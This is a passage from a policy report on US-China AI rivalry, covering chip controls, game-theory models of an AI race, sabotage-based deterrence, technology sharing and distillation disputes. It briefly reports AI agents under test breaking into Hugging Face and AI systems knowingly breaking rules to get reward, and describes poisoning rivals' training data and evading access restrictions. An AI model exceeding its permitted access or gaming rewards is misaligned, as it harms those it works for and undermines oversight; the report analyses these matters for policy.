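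The suspensions are part of the trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in October 2025. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the general licensing requirements for these minerals remain, so Chinese officials can still slow shipments (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

Some minerals give China much more power than others. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium but mines only 36% of the world's antimony, according to US Geological Survey figures in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). American buyers could replace Chinese antimony much sooner than Chinese gallium. The mineral controls have worked as a bargaining tool, helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

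China also restricts exports of know-how. Its October 2025 controls, now suspended, cover technology for processing rare earths and making lithium batteries, fields where foreign companies want to catch up with China. A separate list of restricted technologies has included personalised recommendation algorithms since 2020, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

The two countries' restrictions have become similar. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry condemned the November rule as "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its law in other countries. But China's own controls of October 2025 extended to products that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* observes that China's approval process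 for the H200, which sets quotas and limits where the chips may go, also resembles the American licences.

### Whether the controls preserve the American lead

There is good evidence that a lack of chips holds Chinese companies back. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, and returned to Nvidia's. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and had received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

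But the US lead in models has stayed roughly the same since 2024, while Washington first tightened the controls and then loosened them. Chinese companies might have caught up completely without any controls, but the controls, as Washington has enforced them so far, have not been enough to widen the lead.

Renting probably explains part of this. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China ran at less than $10 billion a year even in their best quarter. Some of the sales at risk would have served customers from other countries, but the difference suggests that Chinese companies got far more computing power from foreign data centres than from licensed imports. If BIS enforces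 the rule strictly, the next two years will be a much better test of the controls than the last four.

Kress expects no loss of revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If she is right, every chip that a Chinese company can't rent will go to one of its competitors. The controls would then help the United States most in how much AI it can run, even if Chinese models stay only a few months behind.

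### Whether they speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Huang has argued for years that shutting American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors, though he has an obvious interest in selling more chips. Nvidia used to have about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and by his account its share has fallen to zero. That figure is out of date because of the deliveries since August, but Chinese companies have clearly moved towards domestic chips, especially for running models they have already trained.

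The H200 licences offer a rough test of his argument. If the American ban were the only reason to buy from Huawei, Chinese companies should have gone back to Nvidia once the ban was lifted. Many wanted to, but their own government stopped them. China now pursues self-sufficiency whether or not Washington allows chip sales, so allowing more would do little to slow Huawei. Beijing may have adopted this policy partly because the earlier bans showed that it couldn't rely on American suppliers.

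China also appears unable to make enough AI chips to meet its own demand. According to the leaked transcript, Huawei can supply roughly 750,000 in 2026 for all Chinese AI companies together, and Liang reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong come close to that number, and Chinese companies already know how to train on them. Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power now to build up its own chip industry.

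American export controls have probably made China try harder to make its own chips, but they have also slowed its progress. Banning sales of finished chips sends Chinese buyers to Huawei, while banning sales of chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can make. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, which would delay Chinese self-sufficiency more than another ban on finished chips would.

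### Controls and talks

The November rule became public three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. The timing may have been more accidental than strategic. Trump had put off tougher limits and told reporters he saw no point in insulting China just before a visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before about delays at the Commerce Department. The department's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is an unusual thing for a department to disclose about its own regulation. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, believes the scandal around Huang was the cause.

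China has been careful so far. A week after threatening countermeasures, its Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by two months. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China needs above all to stop further American controls, and that renewed limits on rare earths would destroy the truce.

Both governments have tried to keep chips out of their conversations about AI safety. American officials excluded advanced chips from the September talks. In Shenzhen, Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, and China's readout called for cooperation on AI risks without referring to the new rule, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This makes the talks easier to hold, since the two sides can discuss accidents without either first giving way on chips. It also leaves the talks exposed, because cancelling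 a round would hurt China much less than cutting off gallium exports. China may therefore be tempted to target the AI Dialogue if it wants to show anger.

That temptation will grow early in 2027. The truce and the suspension of the newer rare-earth controls both end on 10 January, the suspension of the minerals ban ends on 27 January, and data centres with large Chinese customers need licences by 17 February. The US has also announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and Democrats in the new Congress are likely to demand stricter chip controls. Trump has suggested he could allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would give Chinese companies better chips while keeping them a generation or more behind.

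## The arguments for racing and for cooperating

Chip controls are justified only if a lead in AI is worth having. Many American officials and analysts believe that the first country to build AI far better than people at nearly every mental task could gain lasting power over all the others. Their critics think a race to build it could end in disaster for both countries. Game theory can support either side, depending on how much the winner gains, how dangerous it is to rush, and how well each country can see what the other is doing.

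### The case for racing

President Trump has summed up the case for racing as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as an example of how far the idea of a race has spread in the United States. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach very capable AI first.

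The argument for racing is that a small lead could become a large one if AI speeds up AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI system that does first-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of work would take a year. The American lead is now somewhere between four and eight months. If an American company reached that speed six months before its Chinese rivals, it would be five years ahead, measured at today's pace, by the time they began to speed up.

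A lead of that size could matter a great deal in war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. The enemy could then no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the leading country would have what they call a "strategic monopoly".

A lead might also give a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead when it needed to make its systems safe. A country two years ahead, for example, could stop for a year to fix a model that misbehaves and still be ahead. He also expected Washington to use this lead to negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

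Finally, a rival may cheat. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) finds it ironic that China asks both countries to honour their words while it steals American intellectual property and smugglers bring American chips across its border. Smuggling is weak evidence that China would violate a treaty, since smugglers break American laws that China never promised to enforce. But even if China is no more dishonest than other countries, either government could reasonably fear that the other would carry on in secret during a pause. AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that armed forces want some of the abilities that a pause would forbid, such as hacking.

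### The case for cooperating

Accidents with AI can cross borders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which Chinese developers also use. Rendall and colleagues cite reports of the break-in as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. Misuse can cross borders too, because a terrorist can use a model from either country against the other. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May that the official talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University names the same danger, so the two sides already share this goal.

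Racing also leaves less time to make AI safe. Developers can build a powerful system faster if they don't stop to check whether it does what they want. Rendall and colleagues add that a race encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for researchers in the two countries to work on safety together and for the public to debate the risks.

How much this matters depends on how likely a disaster is. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of catastrophe from racing to very capable AI at 15%, which is 50,000 times Compton's limit. The physicists could calculate their risk, but the 15% comes from AI researchers'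 guesses in surveys, and the true figure could be far lower. Even a risk of one in a thousand, though, would be more than 300 times Compton's limit.

The loser of an AI race also has a stake in the safety of the winner's AI. If a Chinese company built very capable AI first, Americans would be much better off if the company kept control of it. So even a government determined to win can have reason to help a rival with safety, whether or not it trusts the rival's intentions.

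A race could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues describe how armed forces that hurry to automate leave their leaders less time to think in a crisis. Because nobody can measure AI power well, each government might believe it would win. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise the stakes in a dispute that could already lead to fighting.

### What Chinese scholars argue

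Chinese scholars who write about relations with the United States mostly argue for cooperation. A newsletter on AI safety in China collected their views in May 2026 under the title *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai thinks that the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become. Xiao Qian thinks that talk of an "AI race" does harm because it increases mistrust and gives developers the wrong incentives. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, argues that only China and the United States can lead the world towards workable rules.

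The advocates of cooperation do not expect much from it. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow subjects where both countries face the same risk, such as methods for testing models. Cai wants any exchange to be reciprocal and says China would not accept rules that the United States set alone. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, has proposed something of a compromise, a "race to the top" on safety.

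These arguments also suit China's interests. A country that is behind gains when the leader slows down, and Cai's warning that security must not become an excuse for restricting open-source models or cloud services is partly a complaint about American controls. Likewise, Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for the US to race comes from technology companies, which would like lighter regulation. Both arguments could still be correct, but it would be a mistake to treat either as neutral expert opinion.

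### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very capable AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

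A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back as long as

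s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D/e

The leader picks the highest level of safety that still keeps the follower from overtaking. This level is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Choosing a safety of 0.6 instead would be risky for the leader, because the follower would then cut corners. The follower could expect 0.4 by cutting corners and winning, but only 0.3 by holding back.

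| Change | Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Double the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Halve the enmity | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Halve both | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

Supporters of racing can point to the second row and supporters of cooperation to the third. The last row is a warning to both. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity, but this also helps the follower catch up. If the lead shrinks as fast as the enmity, nobody is safer. In this model, the best cooperation builds trust without passing on much capability. A complete merger of the two teams would also work, since it would leave no rival to fear.

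The model shows a weakness in the argument that a lead makes development safer. *D* is the distance to the second team, whichever country that team comes from. The closest rival of the leading American company is usually another American company, so a longer lead over China provides little extra time unless American companies also stop racing each other. Some of their leaders say they want this. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support.

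Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster can be more likely when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that could each fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability and 67% if both teams know both. With an enmity of 0.5, the figures are 0% and 42%. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, which it wouldn't have if it knew nothing. More competitors raise the risk in both cases. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80% without this knowledge and 83% with it.

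These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or safety on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also makes the debatable assumption that a disaster hurts every team equally. A later model of companies' behaviour, *To regulate or not* (2019), assumes that the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety. If that were true of very capable AI, the United States could let China take its own risks. That assumption is probably true of a faulty product but not of a system that escapes its makers' control.

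### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who say "if we don't build it, they will" are usually describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a trust dilemma, traditionally called the stag hunt, fits better. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who is sure that his partner will stay does better by staying, but one who expects his partner to leave should leave too. Cooperation can therefore last if both hunters expect it.

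Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, work out when each game applies. The country that gets there first gains *A* and the other gains *B*. A cautious country has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating a hasty one. If either country hurries, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. Against a cautious rival, hurrying pays if

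(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Say that winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a cautious country beats a hasty one 30% of the time. The left side is then 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table gives the American payoffs for costs just below and just above 12, and China's payoffs mirror these.

| Shared cost *c* | Both cautious | Only US hurries | Only China hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (prisoner's dilemma) | 70 | 72 | 48 | 60 |
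| 15 (stag hunt) | 70 | 67 | 43 | 55 |

When the cost is 10, the United States gains 2 points by hurrying while China is cautious. China reasons the same way, so both hurry and end up with 60 points instead of 70. When the cost is 15, hurrying alone loses 3 points, so neither country wants to be the first to break an agreement. But in both cases the United States should hurry if it expects China to. A race can therefore start even when neither country wants one, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways for each to verify what the other is doing.

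This conclusion assumes that the danger is the same whether one country hurries or both do. If so, caution achieves nothing once the rival has started to race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two hasty countries could be more dangerous than one. In that case, a country might do better to stay cautious even if its rival races.

Roussel and colleagues allow for this and for a catastrophe worse than defeat. If governments fear a catastrophe enough, both pause without an agreement. If they fear it less, are nearly level and expect the winner to take everything, both race. In between there can be a stag hunt, or a case that should worry Washington, in which the leader pauses and the follower takes the opportunity to race. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause more likely, as does some uncertainty about whether anyone can build very capable AI. The study has not been peer-reviewed,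 and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing such AI.

Real competitors choose repeatedly rather than once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the best AI is more advanced than safety research can handle, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and this risk can grow as the gap widens. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing can't last, and the companies can hold each other to a safe pace. At levels in between, either outcome is possible.

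For a risk that doesn't grow with the distance from safety, a short formula from the model shows when restraint by both companies pays better than a race:

h > (1 − g)k

Here *h* is the yearly risk of disaster, *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of development, and *k* is the rate at which each company's profits grow when both race. If safety research moves at half the top speed and profits would grow by 10% a year, both companies do better by holding back once the yearly risk passes about 5%. Each would still be tempted to cheat, because it would gain more by racing while its rival held back.

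Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, since a company that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't react afterwards. The United States and China will watch each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide, and more openness would probably make the race safer. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but they think their results might also apply to the two countries.

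Cooperation also depends on timing. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, it was easier to sustain if very capable AI was unlikely to arrive in the next round and cautious development was profitable in the meantime. Once a government believes that such AI is near, it has little future cooperation to lose by racing. The two countries therefore have a better chance of agreeing on restraint now than after a breakthrough that one of them thinks will let it win.

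### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both an open race and a voluntary pause. They argue that a pause without verification would be worthless, and that China would not stand by while the United States built an AI Manhattan Project visible to satellites. They propose relying instead on the threat that rivals would sabotage any AI project aimed at dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that has discouraged nuclear war, and believe it already describes the situation between the great powers.

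The threats escalate in stages. A government would begin by spying on a rival's project and might then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with computer viruses and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defence is impractical because a data centre above ground can't withstand modern missiles and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build.

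They want governments to keep this balance stable by agreeing in advance on the steps of the escalation ladder, building data centres far from cities and promising not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots.

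Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that sabotage could escalate into war. If companies protected their projects well against hackers and spies, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, though they think one might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly starting to improve itself very rapidly.

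The proposal also lacks a clear trigger. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves a little with every model, and no particular step amounts to a bid for dominance. A policy of secret sabotage would also undermine the incident channel. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in training runs often failing by themselves, since this hides an attack, but it also means that a government could suspect sabotage behind every ordinary failure. MAIM is more convincing as a reason for the two countries to be careful than as a policy for either to adopt.

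*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States prepare to withstand whatever AI a rival develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This strategy requires nothing from China, but it does little to reduce the risk that an American system goes wrong.

### Whether there is a second place

So far, a country can clearly come second in AI and still do well. Chinese companies have customers all over the world for models some months behind the best. Abraham and colleagues also consider it plausible that followers in AI benefit significantly from the leader's work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that sees AI as an ordinary technological race, in which countries try to stay competitive but none wins permanently.

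The prediction that the winner takes everything holds only if AI greatly speeds up its own development, the leader keeps its methods secret, and the leader turns better AI into power before others can respond. Each of these conditions is doubtful. Spies could steal the methods, and new weapons would still have to go through testing and production, which take time however clever the designer is. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against very capable AI. Even a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 did not give the United States lasting control over the Soviet Union.

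The best reply from supporters of racing is that a spy can steal a model but not the data centres needed to run 10,000 copies of it. China is also much further behind in chips than in models, so if the number of copies determines how fast research goes, the American advantage may be larger and more durable than the gap between models suggests. A government therefore can't ignore the possibility of a decisive lead, but such a lead is far too uncertain to justify accepting a large risk of disaster.

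Even if the claim is true, it is a poor guide to policy. The more a government would gain by winning, the more reason its rival has to stop it by force. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would let the United States finish. Telling China that the loser will lose everything also raises what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, so the leader has to take more risks to stay ahead.

It is also unclear whether China is running the same race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for dominance through very capable AI is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That is slightly overstated, since Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach such AI, with more than $53 billion of investment. But the Chinese government has behaved differently. If it expected the next two or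 three years to be decisive, it would hardly have left so many H200 chips sitting in Hong Kong. It seems to be preparing for a much longer competition, although Rendall and colleagues warn that it may start to race if it comes to believe that the United States is already racing.

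## What sharing AI technology would give away

Sharing AI technology with a rival can build trust, but it can also shrink the lead the stronger side relies on. The effect depends on what is shared. Model weights and training methods would help China most, and the United States could never take them back. Common safety standards and most test results would help China very little. In the largest known transfer so far, Chinese companies have trained their models on the answers of American models without any sharing agreement.

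### What could change hands

Most AI technology is information, which a government can't take back once the other side has read it. By contrast, a government can switch off a service, such as rented computing power, at any time. It can't recall chips it has sold, but it can refuse to sell more.

| What changes hands | What the receiver can do with it | Can the giver undo it? | Does it speed up the rival? |
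|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, alter and copy a finished model | No | Yes, at once, but less as the model ages |
| Training methods | Build every later model better | No | Yes, for years |
| Chips | Train and run models | Only by stopping further supply | Yes |
| Chip designs | Make similar chips, given a good enough factory | No | Little at present |
| Lists of software flaws | Repair its own systems or attack others | No, but repairs remove most of the danger | In hacking more than in AI |
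| Test results | See how its models compare | No | Little |
| Test methods | Find dangerous abilities, or train for them | No | Depends on the detail |
| Staff know-how | Avoid mistakes that others have already made | No | Yes |

Model weights are easy to move. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each take up 2.8 terabytes and would fit on a single hard drive. A Chinese company that obtained the weights of the best American model would immediately have a model just as capable, though it still wouldn't know how to build the next one. It could also use the model to generate training data, and the American developer couldn't monitor its queries or block its account.

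Model weights already move from China to the United States. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Training methods are worth more in the long run. Suppose an American company teaches a Chinese one a method that halves the compute needed for a given result. If the compute behind leading models quadruples every year, the method is worth six months of growth. The American company already uses it, so only the Chinese company gains. Such a method can be just a few words long, which makes its export impossible to control. Bucknall and colleagues mention, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks.

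A shared chip design would be of limited use to China now because Chinese factories can't buy the machines that print the finest circuits. The design would become more valuable as those factories improved, and by then whoever shared it couldn't take it back.

AI models can now find flaws in software that human experts have missed. A government that receives a list of unrepaired flaws in hospital software can protect its own hospitals or attack someone else's. Most of the danger ends once users have installed the repairs, so it makes sense to tell the software's maker first and the rival government afterwards. Even then, the list would show the rival how good the sender's best model is at hacking.

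Test results can be sensitive for a similar reason. The US government already publishes its results for Chinese models, which gives away almost nothing. If it shared a result for an unreleased American model, Beijing would learn how long the American lead is and that a certain ability is within reach.

Engineers know which experiments failed, and companies rarely publish those failures. A visitor can learn in one conversation that an approach failed after three months and a great deal of compute, and a contract cannot undo that disclosure.

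### Why safety knowledge is seldom only about safety

Training that makes a model obey also makes it more useful. A company that trusts a model not to delete files outside the project folder can leave it to work alone for hours, and an army could use the same reliability.

The training also works for any rule the developer chooses, so a method for making a model refuse to help with a biological weapon could also make it refuse to discuss politics. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude model to write "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks the purpose was to train DeepSeek's models to steer users away from forbidden subjects.

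Sharing tests raises a different problem, because developers can also use a detailed test of a dangerous skill to train a model in it. A hacking test consists of tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and an automatic scorer that records whether the attack worked. A safety tester runs the model on these tasks and records its score. A developer who wants a model that is better at hacking can use the same tasks and scorer, letting the model try each task thousands of times and adjusting its weights to favour whatever succeeded.

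Some evidence suggests that developers value models that grade answers well. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against fixed criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in training.

Testers also need to draw out a model's full capabilities to learn how dangerous it could be. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the techniques for doing this can directly improve a rival's models. Two governments could avoid much of this problem by telling each other which dangers they test for and what they found, while keeping the test tasks secret. Early experiments suggest that one party can test another's model without revealing the test questions.

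### Which safety research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of safety research for four risks of working with a rival. Joint work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities, or help the rival in particular to catch up. It might also expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. And a hostile partner might use it to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

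| Area | Example | Main worry | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner rigs the method so that it can cheat | Better |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country bends the standard to its own advantage | Better |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner misuses the computers or tampers with them | Worse |
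| Evaluation | Joint tests of models | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model, or gain access to the model itself | Worse |

Sharing protocols gives little away because they mostly record what both countries already know. For the same reason, they may not make either side's models much safer. They help by giving both sides the same terms and procedures, which matters more for reporting an accident than for preventing one.

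How much sharing gives away varies at least as much within each area as between areas. A joint test for biased answers reveals far less than a joint test for hacking. Likewise, sharing the British government's testing software, Inspect, gives away nothing because anyone can already use it, whereas a shared cluster would give a partner real computing power.

Two countries could agree on standards for protecting model weights from theft while keeping the details of their own defenses secret, as they already do with encryption. But most of the leading Chinese companies publish their weights, so China has much less to protect and less reason to join.

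Bucknall and colleagues' ranking is a guide to what would be least dangerous to share. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so the ranking may not show what would be most worth sharing. They also point out that American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and that since 2017 Chinese researchers have been the Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety.

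### Distillation

Distillation is an ordinary technique that companies often use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is about training a model on answers from a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it repeatedly.

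The American accusations concern a much larger effort. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. According to Euronext (2026), Anthropic told two senators in June that operators linked to Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or 640,000 a day. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

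Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic's investigators compared internet addresses, payment methods and the data attached to each request. They say this led them to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. They also say MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

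The evidence is detailed, and other companies confirmed parts of it. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's description of its own records, and Anthropic supports the export controls that its findings help justify.

The US government took up the accusations in April, when a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", most of them based in China. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also claimed that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs left out the cost of data it had obtained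 through distillation. They were more cautious about the Chinese state, saying the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes this from government direction.

#### How much it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor among several. Moonshot denies that any of K3's improvements came from distillation and credits the model's design.

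A rough calculation suggests that distillation can't be the whole explanation. If each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the total would be about 29 billion tokens. A large model learns from more than ten trillion in its first stage of training, so these answers would add less than 0.3%. They could still matter a great deal in the later stages, when developers use small amounts of excellent material to refine particular skills such as programming.

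The agencies accuse Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, for its K2 and K3 models. But Fable 5 came out only weeks before K3, so it could have shaped only the end of K3's training. The White House conceded in its memo that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

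The next year should provide better evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI say they have disrupted several campaigns. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November 2026, is already late. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the crackdown on distillation to slow smaller updates first, and the new limits on rented chips to slow the flagship models that need large training runs. But the two measures came so close together that their effects may be hard to separate.

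American companies can close an account, but they can't remove what a Chinese model has already learned from their models' answers. Anthropic warns that copies made this way are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since some safeguards are filters that run alongside the model on the company's servers, and a competitor who collects only the answers doesn't get them.

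#### Beijing's answer

China's Commerce Ministry replied to the September advisory within a day. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures against any sanctions, according to Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry also claimed that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

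That countercharge is weaker than it sounds because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and their developers generally let others build on them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts to get around these restrictions.

The complaint about double standards is stronger when it concerns where American companies got their own data. Authors, artists and news organisations have sued them for training on their work without permission, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, as Fortune (2026) notes. Distillation itself is also legal, and breaking a company's terms of service is not necessarily theft.

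Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitment. Some Chinese developers have since asked their regulator which kinds of distillation count as theft. An agreed definition might be more useful to Washington than another accusation. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to put offenders on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. By mid-October, Washington had not listed anyone for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

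### Stolen secrets

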